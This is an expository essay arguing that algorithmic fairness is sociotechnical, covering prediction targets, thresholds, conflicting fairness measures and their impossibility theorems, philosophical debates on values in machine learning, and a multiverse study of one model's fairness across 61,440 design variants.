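# Why algorithmic fairness is sociotechnical: developers' values, affected groups and public debate

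## The claim and the terms it uses

Algorithmic fairness is the absence of unjust differences between people or groups in decisions that involve an algorithm. The topic developed around software that scores people and places. Health systems use such software to choose patients for extra medical care, police forces to decide where officers patrol, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A wrong score can lead to a patient missing a nurse's visit or a defendant being jailed, so researchers study when these scores are fair and how to fix the ones that are not.

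Much research on algorithmic fairness focuses on data and code. Other researchers hold that fairness also depends on the values of the people who build a system, the groups it affects, and public argument about what fair treatment is. They call algorithmic fairness *sociotechnical*. The word can refer to a nearly trivial claim (people write software, so people matter) or to a quite demanding one.

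### The parts of a scoring system

A *model* is the part of a system that turns data about a person or place into a prediction or score. Developers usually build one by training: they feed a program thousands of past cases with recorded outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its predictions fit those outcomes well. The recorded quantity it is trained to predict is the *prediction target*, also called the label. Choosing a target can be difficult because organisations often have no record of the thing they care about. A health insurer that wants to find its sickest members has no direct record of sickness, but it does have bills, diagnosis codes and hospital stays. A police force wants to know where crimes will happen, but its records cover only crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. In these cases, developers train the model on a *proxy*, a measurable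 quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

A score has no effect until someone attaches an action to it, usually by setting a *threshold*. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, define the rule so that the system outputs 1, meaning "flag this case", if and only if the score reaches the threshold. The data do not determine the threshold, which depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For scores that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a miss is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad. If the score is a reliable probability and a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging does less expected harm whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). A ratio of 2.6 puts the threshold near 28%, and a ratio of 15 puts it near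 6%. A defendant with a 10% risk would therefore be flagged at the second threshold but not the first, even though the model and data are the same.

A *protected group* is a set of people who share an attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which law or widely held moral belief forbids unjustified differences in treatment. Computer scientists often call this a "sensitive attribute". Bian and You point out that deleting the attribute from the data guarantees little, because the remaining attributes can carry the same information. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode reveals a good deal about race. They also note that most existing measures of fairness handle one attribute with two values. A hospital can pass a test that compares Black with white patients, pass another that compares women with men, and still treat Black women unfairly.

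### What "sociotechnical" means

Whitworth, in *A Brief Introduction to Sociotechnical Systems*, traces the word "sociotechnical" to the Tavistock Institute, a British research body that introduced it in the 1950s for cases in which the needs of a technology conflicted with those of a community, such as longwall coal mining in England. The opposing doctrine was Taylorism, which broke jobs into their most efficient pieces.

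In current use, a *sociotechnical system* consists of people, institutions and technology that produce an outcome together, so that no part explains it alone. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on risk evaluation, lists hardware, software, human operators, organisational structures, work processes and the outside environment as elements. The defining feature of such a system is that these elements depend on each other. For example, a programme might offer extra care to patients with high scores. Its technical components are the records, the model and the screen that displays the list. Its social components include the nurses who work through the list, the manager who set the number of places, and the patients, some of whom cannot get time off work to see a doctor. Those patients have sparse records, so a model that learns from the records may score them low. Nobody then calls them, and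 their records remain sparse the next year.

Analysts tend to overlook remedies that fall outside the boundary they draw around a system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes this criticism of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment whose glossary defines a system as one or more AI models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters. That definition covers changes an engineer can make to the model, filter or interface, but leaves out staff training requirements, working protocols and outright bans.

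### The argument for a sociotechnical view

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) apply this idea to fairness in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*. They posted it as a preprint and published it the following year in *Information Systems Journal*. They take their definition of "sociotechnical" from Sarker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019), who argued in *The Sociotechnical Axis of Cohesion for the IS Discipline* that the sociotechnical perspective is the common foundation of information systems (IS), the field that studies how organisations use computing.

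Dolata and colleagues argue that fairness is an inherently social concept, and that what a fairness technique achieves depends on how technical and social structures influence each other. They object to viewing fairness as a new technology that reduces discrimination in automated decisions.

They begin by describing the making of algorithms as a social practice. Developers choose a target, decide which records to keep, and stop testing when the results look good enough. *Epistemic values* guide part of this work. These are standards for good knowledge, such as accuracy, consistency and generalisability (whether a model that works on old cases also works on new ones). *Contextual values* also influence the work. These are moral, political, commercial or personal concerns that affect technical choices, such as a client's wish to keep costs down.

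The two kinds of value are hard to separate in practice. Suppose 90% of patients belong to a majority group. One model is right for 95% of the majority and 70% of the minority, which gives it an overall accuracy of 92.5%. Another is right for 92% of the majority and 90% of the minority, which gives it an overall accuracy of 91.8%. A developer who picks the first model because it is more accurate overall is applying an epistemic standard, but is also accepting, perhaps without noticing, a much worse service for the minority.

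Dolata and colleagues add that algorithms affect individuals, groups and whole societies, including many people who never use the software, and that algorithms are objects of public debate. Nobody denies that a score affects the person who receives it, but a sceptic will want evidence that affected people and public debate in turn influence who gets helped or harmed.

The argument grew out of a systematic review in which Dolata and colleagues examined the underlying assumptions of 310 articles. Technical researchers tend to assume that engineers can specify fairness and then build it into an automated decision. Social researchers start with justice, power and people's experience of being judged, and can leave the model's inner workings unexamined. Both groups may be right about the part they study. The sociotechnical objection is that studying only the technical or the social part treats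 the other as fixed, although a change in either can alter both.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 software engineering papers with 25 from the human sciences and found that the split identified in the review persists. All 45 engineering papers defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 treated it as a formal, mathematical property of the software. The human-science papers tied fairness to history, structural inequality and power. Valença and de Souza Santos had planned to record which metrics both sets used, but dropped the question for the human-science papers because it made no sense there. Selection explains part of the contrast. They included human-science papers that studied the social impact of algorithms or criticised engineers' approaches, so a sociology paper that accepted a statistical measure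 was less likely to be included.

Bian and You argue that self-consistent equations cannot fully solve a real problem if their social meaning is lost. They therefore strongly disagree with a view they report hearing in conversation and in peer review, that mathematical correctness matters far more than societal considerations, which are not a computer scientist's job. That view has some merit, because a measure with muddled mathematics helps nobody, and Bian and You devote half of their own argument to calling for better-defined measures.

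Differences in vocabulary make the dispute worse. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, describe how law, the social sciences, the humanities and computer science use the same word for different things. They argue that no single conception of fairness is the natural one. People fix the meaning each time they write a definition, an equation or a line of code. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness as sociotechnical system*, also try to get the disciplines talking, by treating fairness as a system with a social and a formal subsystem and sorting the information that flows within it into seven categories.

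### Three measures, and why they conflict

Bian and You tabulate twenty measures of fairness. Three of them carry most of the debate.

- *Statistical parity* holds when the system flags the same share of each group.
- *Equal error rates* hold when the groups have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of flagged people among those for whom the predicted outcome does not occur. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of flagged people among those for whom it does.
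- *Equal positive predictive value* holds when a flag is equally reliable in each group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs.

Different people have reason to care about each measure. A defendant who would not have reoffended worries about the false positive rate, while the judge who reads the flag wants to know how often flags are right.

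Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. The outcome occurs for half of group A and a fifth of group B; these shares are the groups' *base rates*. The model's true positive rate and positive predictive value are both 80% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome occurs (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged, outcome occurs | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, outcome does not occur | 100 | 40 |
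| Not flagged, outcome occurs | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, outcome does not occur | 400 | 760 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% |

In both groups, four-fifths of flags are correct, and the system flags four-fifths of the people for whom the outcome occurs. But among people for whom the outcome does not occur, members of group A are four times as likely to be flagged as members of the other group. The system also fails statistical parity. One common version, the "80% rule", requires the lower flag rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one, and here it is 0.4 times.

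The gap follows from arithmetic. Write *p* for the base rate. In a group of *N* people, the correct flags number TPR × *pN*. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, the wrong flags number (1 − PPV)/PPV times the correct ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people for whom the outcome does not occur gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Chouldechova published the identity, writing TPR as 1 minus the false negative rate, while examining the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. If an imperfect model has the same PPV in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates and true positive rates cannot both match across the groups.

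Equalizing the false positive rates, which are 20% in group A and 5% in group B, makes the system worse in other ways. If group B's rate rises to 20% while its true positive rate stays at 80%, the system makes 160 correct and 160 wrong flags there, so a flag in group B is correct only half the time. If group A's rate instead falls to 5% while 80% of its flags remain correct, the system finds only 100 of the 500 people in group A for whom the outcome occurs.

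Statistical parity can also force errors, even when predictions are flawless. If the total number of flags stays at 700 and each group gets 350, at least 150 flags in group B must be wrong, and at least 150 people in group A who should be flagged will not be.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a related result for scores, with no threshold involved. They set three conditions. *Calibration within groups* means that, in each group, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 go on to have the outcome, and likewise for other scores. The other two are balance conditions. People for whom the outcome occurs should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people for whom it does not.

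A few lines of algebra show the clash. Let *x* be the average score of people for whom the outcome does not occur, and *y* the average score of those for whom it does. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

$$(1-p)x + py = p, \quad \text{so} \quad (1-p)x = p(1-y)$$

Balance requires the same *x* and the same *y* in both groups. With the base rates above, group A needs *x* = 1 − *y* and group B needs *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. Both equations hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the base rates to be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

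These theorems support part of the sociotechnical claim. No score can satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness in ordinary conditions, so somebody has to choose among the measures, and the mathematics does not determine which to choose. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a choice. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The right choice also depends on what happens to flagged people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than the rest. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. With the numbers above and an extra twelve months for a flag, non-reoffenders in group A would serve 1.8 months more on average than those in group B. If a flag brings extra medical care instead,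 false positives are mostly harmless, and the harm comes from failing to flag people who need the care.

The theorems show that a choice exists, but not that developers' values, affected groups or public pressure actually steer it. They hold for any method of scoring, so a panel of human judges would face the same conflict. They also take the base rate, *p*, as given. In practice *p* comes from records, and whether those records count the outcome equally well in both groups is an empirical question.

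### What would count for and against the claim

The claim can be tested by changing the builders, the affected groups or the public response, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether different people are helped or harmed.

The natural way to test the claim about developers is to give several teams the same records and brief. If their models flag different people, and the differences match differences in what the teams value, that supports the claim. If the differences instead reflect skill, and disappear once the weaker teams get better training, the problem is quality control.

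The case for including affected groups is harder to make. A model used with the same threshold in two populations may well have different error rates in each, but the identity above shows that unequal base rates can produce such a gap even if nobody reacts to the system. Better evidence would be that people respond to the system, by avoiding a clinic or reporting fewer crimes, and that their response changes its later decisions.

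Testing whether public dispute changes a system requires comparing the system before and after the dispute, ideally alongside a similar system that received no public attention. A company's apology or a new definition of fairness in a journal is weak evidence. The comparison has to show a change in which people the system flags.

It is hard to change one component while holding everything else fixed, because if the components depend on each other, as claimed, a change in one will disturb the rest. Researchers can briefly hold the setting fixed in a laboratory, but only by leaving out most of what defines it. Case histories include that context but rarely isolate a cause.

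The claim needs evidence of interaction, meaning that the effect of changing a model depends on where it is used. Evidence that people matter is not enough, because a critic could accept all of it and still argue that social causes act through the data and the code, so fairness requires only that engineers measure and correct those. The critic would be right if replacing an old model with a new one reduced the harm to a group by the same amount everywhere, since engineers could then judge the models without considering the setting. If the same replacement helps in one hospital, does nothing in a second and hurts in a third, no property of the model alone can determine whether it is fair. That result would support the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that fairness belongs to the social setting and not to the tool. For example, lowering the threshold for extra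 care reaches more sick patients at a clinic with places available. At a clinic whose programme is full, it only lengthens the list, and staff still choose patients from that list by their existing rule.

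## How developers' values enter a model

Engineers' prejudices, clients and deadlines sometimes affect the software they write. That alone gives the sociotechnical view little support, since a company could respond with better hiring and supervision. Some philosophers defend a stronger claim, that even an ideal engineer could not build a scoring system without relying on moral or political judgements. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson imagines a "superhuman engineer" with no interest in money or status. Johnson sets aside the failings of real engineers and the injustices recorded in historical data, and asks whether the remaining design decisions could be free of values even in principle.

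### The value-free ideal

The argument draws on an older dispute about science. In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists work within paradigms, sets of assumptions that include their own standards of success. Critics called this relativism. In 1977 Kuhn replied with a list of standards that scientists in any paradigm could use: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (roughly, leading to new findings). These are the best-known epistemic values. Larry Laudan called standards of this kind "cognitive values" in 1984, and Helen Longino called them "constitutive values" in 1990, to distinguish them from the contextual values of the surrounding society.

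The *value-free ideal* is the view that only epistemic values should guide an inference from evidence to a conclusion. The name is misleading because Kuhn's standards are themselves values, and they can conflict. The ideal allows people to choose which problems to work on based on contextual values. A hospital could choose to predict diabetes rather than asthma because diabetes costs it more. The hospital would still meet the ideal if its developers then chose a model based only on epistemic values such as accuracy and simplicity.

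### Many models fit the same data

Suppose a hospital's records show that every patient over 65 had at least three chronic illnesses and needed emergency care within a year. Every other patient had fewer than three and didn't need emergency care. A model that flags patients over 65 fits these records perfectly, and so does one that flags patients with three or more chronic illnesses. The two models give different answers for a 50-year-old with five chronic illnesses, and the records provide no basis for choosing between them.

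Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*. More data would settle this case, but as Johnson points out, more than one hypothesis always fits any finite body of evidence. Developers therefore have to assume something that is not in the data. Assuming that the future will resemble the past is not enough, because the resemblance could be in the pattern of ages or in the pattern of illnesses. Andrews (2025) makes a related argument in *The Immortal Science of ML* against the idea that machine learning allows inference without theory.

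Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, argues that contextual values are the natural way to fill the gap. The argument uses the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which compares learning algorithms across every possible set of facts. David Wolpert published a version of it in 1996. For example, if three new patients each either will or will not need emergency care, there are eight possible combinations. Any prediction about one patient is right in four combinations and wrong in the other four. Averaged over all eight, every algorithm therefore gets 1.5 of the three predictions right, no better than tossing a coin.

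Dotan concludes that accuracy cannot favour one theory over another unless we already assume something about the problem. Other epistemic values do not obviously help. *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, a conference summary by Dotan, defines these values as rules of thumb that supposedly make the chosen theory more likely to be true. Averaged over all possible data, a preference for simple theories does no better than guessing, so it no longer counts as epistemic. A theorem is appealing because it covers every field, whereas case studies of biased research can only show that some scientists are imperfect or that some subjects are politically sensitive.

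The problem is the averaging, because giving all eight combinations equal weight amounts to assuming that past patients tell us nothing about future ones. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, calls this assumption question-begging. A weaker version of the theorem still holds, according to which every learning algorithm does badly in some possible circumstances. Developers therefore need assumptions about their circumstances, but those assumptions can be ordinary factual beliefs. For example, a doctor who knows that chronic illness drives emergency admissions more than age does can choose between the two tied models.

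One could ask what justifies the doctor's belief, and what justifies that justification, until there are no more answers to give. Sterkenburg observes that contextual values would not help at that point either. If they could supply the missing foundation, they would solve the problem of induction, which philosophers have debated since David Hume. Underdetermination shows that developers add something to the data, but showing that they add anything moral or political requires a further argument.

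### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953) based such an argument on the possibility of error in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He started from the premise that evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

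The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000. Ratti and Russo (2024), in *Science and values*, summarise one of her examples, in which a scientist must choose a significance level for a study of an air pollutant. A lenient standard of proof risks needless alarm and regulation, while a strict one risks leaving people exposed to a toxic pollutant. More data can reduce both risks, but with the same data, lowering one raises the other.

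For a scoring system, this weighing is the source of the 1/(1 + *k*) threshold, where *k* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Write *p* for the probability that the outcome occurs, *cFP* for the cost of a false positive and *cFN* for the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a person does harm only if the outcome would not have occurred, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *cFP*. Not flagging does harm only if the outcome occurs, so its expected cost is *p* × *cFN*. Flagging is better when

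$$(1-p) \times cFP < p \times cFN$$

Rearranging gives the same threshold in terms of the two costs:

$$p > \frac{cFP}{cFP + cFN}$$

If developers assign a loss of 1 to a false positive and 9 to a false negative, the threshold is 10%. If they assign the same loss to both errors, it is 50%. For a patient with a 20% chance of having a serious disease, losses of 1 and 9 give an expected loss of 0.8 for flagging the patient for a scan and 1.8 for not flagging, so the hospital should flag. With equal losses of 1, the figures are 0.8 and 0.2, so it should not.

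To set the threshold for a cancer-screening model, someone has to decide how many unnecessary scans would be as bad as one missed cancer, though they don't have to value a missed cancer in money. A threshold of 50% is not neutral, because it treats the two errors as equally bad, which would be a strange judgment in cancer screening.

The rule assumes that the organisation can act on every flag. If a care programme has only 200 places and gives them to the patients with the highest scores, the threshold is the 200th-highest score. Much of the value judgement then lies in the decision to fund 200 places.

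The harm from an error can also differ between people. Johnson cites the philosopher Clinton Castro's remark that in American criminal justice "it's already disproportionately costly to be black", and argues that a full weighing of inductive risk should take this into account. Suppose a miss always does 3 units of harm, but a wrongful flag does 1 unit to a white defendant and 2 to a Black defendant. The rule then gives thresholds of 25% and 40%, so the court would flag a white defendant with a 30% risk but not a Black defendant with the same risk. Many people would object to a court treating defendants differently because of their race, even for this reason. But a single threshold ignores the difference in harm, so keeping one is also a judgement about fairness.

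### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses. In his view, their job is to say how probable each hypothesis is, and other people can then decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe leaves open whether a doctor will inject it into a child or a vet will inject it into a pet monkey. A doctor who thinks that using a bad batch is 1,000 times worse than discarding a good one should discard the batch if the chance of contamination is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For a vet who thinks it is 20 times worse, the threshold is 1/21, or nearly 5%. If the chance is 1%, the doctor should discard the batch and the vet should use it. A scientist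 can serve both by reporting the 1% chance, whereas simply declaring the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them.

Developers can often follow this advice. Johnson notes that Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending, lists five steps in managing a defendant's case: assessment, interpretation, planning, implementation and evaluation. Tools like COMPAS belong to the first step. A judge might use the score to decide on bail, while another official might use it to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. Mistakes have different consequences in the two cases, so it makes sense for the company to let the user set the threshold.

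Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view. He also admitted that his view does not resemble ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

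Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, later revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering how they must communicate their results. The form of the results matters in software too, because a developer who converts probabilities into "low", "medium" and "high" risk sets two thresholds before any judge sees the result.

### Choices that come before the probability

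Jeffrey's scientist starts with a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Developers usually have to choose both.

The prediction target determines which event a model's probabilities refer to. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. A model trained on rearrests will estimate average risks of 24% and 15%, and its estimates will match the arrest records perfectly. No single threshold for both groups corrects the difference, because the scores measure the risk of rearrest and a judge cares about the risk of reoffending. In healthcare, using cost as a proxy for illness raises a similar problem.

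The choice of features (the facts about a person that a model uses) also changes the probability. Suppose a model that uses only age and criminal record gives each of 100 defendants a 20% risk. Adding their neighbourhood splits them into 50 people with a 10% risk and 50 with a 30% risk. Both sets of scores can be well calibrated, but with a threshold of 25%, the first model flags nobody and the second flags 50 people. The second model is better by epistemic values because it separates people by risk more finely. A developer might still leave neighbourhood out because it carries information about race. Jeffrey defined the scientist's task relative to "currently available evidence", and here the developer decides what evidence is available to the model.

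A *loss function* is the numerical penalty that training is designed to minimise. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain medical history go on to need hospital care. If training minimises the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the best prediction for these patients is 0.3. If it minimises the absolute difference, the best prediction is 0, because being exactly right about 70% of the patients outweighs being completely wrong about the rest. If it minimises the squared difference but counts errors on patients who need care nine times as heavily, the best prediction is about 0.79.

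A developer who follows Jeffrey can rule out the last two options, since they do not produce honest probabilities. But several loss functions do, and they penalise overconfidence to different degrees. If an event happens, squared error penalises a model that gave it a 1% chance about four times as heavily as a model that gave it a 50% chance. With logarithmic loss, another common choice, the penalty is more than six times as heavy. When no available model fits everyone well, the two functions can favour different models.

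Developers must also decide how much evidence they need before releasing a model. Suppose they test one on 950 people from a majority group and 50 from a minority, and it is wrong about 10% of each. The margin of error is roughly 2 percentage points for the majority and 8 for the minority, so the true error rate for the minority could plausibly be as high as 18%. Whether to release the model or collect more data depends on how much harm the delay and the errors would each do, so Rudner's argument applies here too.

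The philosopher Gregor Betz, whom Ratti and Russo cite as a recent defender of Jeffrey's position, argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainty explicit. This helps, and the developers in the last example should publish both margins of error. But there is a limit to how much they can report, because ten design decisions with two options each produce 1,024 possible models, and a judge cannot compare that many scores for every defendant.

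A defender of the value-free ideal could answer that choosing a target is part of choosing a problem, which the ideal always left open to contextual values. I think this is correct, but it makes the ideal much less relevant to fairness, because a defendant whose score depends on a badly chosen target gains little from neutrality in the later steps.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies this kind of analysis to software that predicts reoffending. Biddle argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them involves trade-offs that reflect values. As Sterkenburg summarises the account, these arise at six stages:

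- framing the problem
- choosing data
- balancing accuracy against explainability
- choosing a conception of fairness
- choosing the form of the output
- deciding how much to disclose

Developers also make choices at the explainability and disclosure stages. A complex model might predict reoffending slightly better than a points table that a defendant could check by hand, and a company might keep either one secret to protect its business. Biddle discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about the use of proprietary scores in sentencing.

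Buchholz, a bioethics researcher at ETH Zürich, and a co-author dispute the common view that only contextual values can settle the balance between accuracy and interpretability. Even where Biddle is right that a choice reflects values, how much that choice changes who gets flagged is a separate, empirical question.

### Can the two kinds of value be separated?

The value-free ideal depends on a distinction between epistemic and contextual values. Johnson argues that no such distinction exists, using two arguments that build on Longino's work.

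One argument concerns how people justify their choice of standards. Longino's alternative to Kuhn's list of standards for judging theories includes novelty, complexity of interaction and applicability to human needs. Kuhn's standard of consistency favours theories that agree with accepted ones, whereas novelty favours theories that depart from them. Longino argues that if the accepted theories have helped to keep women subordinate, preferring consistency helps to preserve that situation. Defending Kuhn's list by saying that only epistemic standards matter assumes the point at issue. Johnson expects that engineers who try to justify one method over another will likewise appeal to the system's purpose and social setting.

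Johnson finds the other argument more compelling, that an epistemic value takes on the social values of the setting in which people apply it. The American drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, research showed that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to simplicity, because researchers assumed one kind of body, a male one. In a different society the standard body might have been female, or researchers might have studied both sexes equally. Johnson argues that some such arrangement is unavoidable, so social values always affect how people apply simplicity.

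The Ambien case is less decisive than it looks because the single dose was also a factual mistake, which researchers who cared only about accuracy would have had a reason to correct. Simplicity conflicted with accuracy, and both are on Kuhn's list. The case does show that people find errors only where they look for them, and whom they choose to study may well reflect whose health they consider important.

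Sterkenburg finds Johnson's reasoning "not fully successful". Part of the reply concerns what it means for a choice to be value-laden. Any design choice follows from somebody's decision to build the system, and most have effects that people care about, so it is trivially true that design choices are value-laden in a causal sense. Sterkenburg therefore asks what reasons motivate a choice and what reasons would justify it.

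Some of these reasons are epistemic. Under a basic learning rule, a developer takes a set of candidate models and chooses the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Statistical learning theory guarantees that if the set is limited enough and there are enough training cases, the chosen model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best candidate in the set. Simplicity, in the sense of a limited set, is a provable condition for this guarantee, and a developer can cite the proof in any society.

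Sterkenburg's practical example is a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. They had an epistemic reason for the design of its network, which they based on facts about images, such as that a detector for some shape is useful in more than one part of a picture. Other decisions had practical reasons. They used squared error as the loss function instead of counting misclassified digits because the training method needs a smooth function. The theory itself assumes that all cases are independent draws from the same source, partly because this makes the mathematics easier.

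Sterkenburg concludes that judgements in practice inevitably go beyond the purely epistemic, but that reducing every epistemic reason to a contextual value is unhelpful. This seems right, but it leaves a gap that matters for fairness, because many of the judgements in the digit example concern convenience and computing time. Sterkenburg leaves open whether these belong with ethical and social values, and suggests that ethical and social values may enter through links with other stages, such as formulating the problem and accepting the finished model. The inductive-risk argument, which Sterkenburg does not contest, provides a more direct link to ethics, because the threshold rule is based on harms to people.

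### Which influences are legitimate?

If contextual values will influence a model anyway, people need some way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* sorts the existing proposals by what they examine:

| Kind of proposal | What makes an influence legitimate |
|---|---|
| Axiological | The value itself is acceptable, as fairness or transparency might be |
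| Consequentialist | The results are acceptable, which engineers often take to mean good performance |
| Functionalist | The value plays a permitted role in the reasoning |
| Coordinative | The choice meets standards that other people expect developers to follow |
| Systemic | The institutions around the work meet certain conditions |

Under Douglas's functionalist proposal, values may help determine how much evidence is enough, but they may not count directly for or against a claim. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes that values must not drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. Under both proposals, a developer may lower a threshold because missed cancers are worse than unnecessary scans, but may not throw out bad test results because the client wants to launch the product.

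The tests are less useful for choosing a prediction target. An insurer that wants to control spending could train a model to predict cost without suppressing evidence or fixing the result in advance. It could pass both tests and still direct care away from people who need it.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* suggests judging the proposals themselves by whether they lead to systems that suit their purpose, users and setting, a standard it calls contextual adequacy. This counts against the view that any value is acceptable if the model performs well. One of the paper's examples is a recruitment tool that scores the sentiment of job applications. It labels "I am a highly motivated individual" positive and a plain statement of interest in a software job neutral. The tool might measure sentiment accurately and still put applicants from some cultures at a disadvantage. Contextual adequacy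 is less helpful when people disagree about a system's purpose. The paper accepts that some purposes are unacceptable but does not offer a general method for identifying them.

Ratti and Russo argue that methods can promote values nobody intended, whatever the reasons for choosing them. For example, a developer might remove a feature from a model to protect a minority's privacy. If that feature helped the model recognise illness in people from the minority, removing it could leave more of them without care. Reviewers would miss this harm if they looked only at the developer's intentions, so they also need to examine the effects of the change.

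One partial solution is for developers to state their value judgements openly. Johnson discusses a method by the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, which adjusts reoffending predictions so that their distribution is the same for Black and white defendants. They chose this form of statistical parity because rearrest records are biased against Black people, and they left it to "policymakers and ethicists" to evaluate the choice. Johnson approves of this openness but doubts that the same rule suits every group. Women commit fewer crimes than men, so equalising predictions between the sexes could be a mistake.

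Johnson recommends outside oversight, perhaps by extending the powers of the American drug regulator or by creating review boards like those that approve medical research. A board could require developers to state how bad they considered each kind of error when they set a threshold, but its members would still have to agree on how bad each error is. Suppose a prosecutor thinks that detaining someone who would not have reoffended is as bad as releasing someone who does, and a defence lawyer thinks it is ten times as bad. The prosecutor would detain people whose probability of reoffending is above 50%, and the defence lawyer only those above about 91%. Both views can pass Douglas's test, and a more accurate model would not settle the disagreement.

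## What studies of developers show about their influence

A model can depend on value judgements without depending much on who makes them. A developer's values affect people only if reasonable designs would treat the same people differently, and who the developers are matters only if they would choose different designs. Researchers have measured the effect of design choices by building many versions of one model, and the effect of developers by giving many people the same task.

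### One model in 61,440 versions

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) uses multiverse analysis, a method borrowed from psychology. Researchers normally make a series of small decisions about how to prepare and analyse their data, then report one result. In a multiverse analysis, they list the plausible options for each decision, run every combination and report all the results.

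The model in this case predicts whether a person has public health insurance, such as Medicaid. The data come from a US Census Bureau survey and cover people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 a year. Simson and colleagues varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave out race, sex or both as predictors | 4 |
| Which racial groups, if any, to drop from the training data | 5 |
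| Whether to rescale numerical data | 2 |
| Whether and how to sort ages into bands | 4 |
| Whether and how to sort incomes into bands | 4 |
| How to turn categories into numbers | 2 |
| Which type of model to use | 4 |
| How to split the data between training and testing | 4 |
| Where to set the cutoff for the final decision | 3 |

The options combine into 61,440 versions. Simson and colleagues scored each one by its *equalized odds difference*, which is the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in the true positive rate and the other in the false positive rate. With more than two groups, the measure uses the pair that differ most. A score of 0 means the rates are equal, and 1 is the worst possible score.

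The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% and correlated only weakly with the fairness score (0.19). Many versions performed about equally well overall but differed greatly in fairness, so a team that chose among them on performance alone would leave fairness to chance.

Most of the variation in fairness scores came from two decisions that look routine, how to split the data and where to set the cutoff. The split accounted for 37.5% of the variance and the cutoff for 8.1%. Another 31.3% came from the combination of the two, because the best cutoff depended on the split. For example, one cutoff treated only the 10% of people with the lowest model scores as uninsured. It produced the least fair models when the split kept the share of insured people equal in the training and test data, but the fairest models on average with any other split. No other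 decision or combination accounted for as much as 1%, including leaving out race, which is probably the first thing many people would try.

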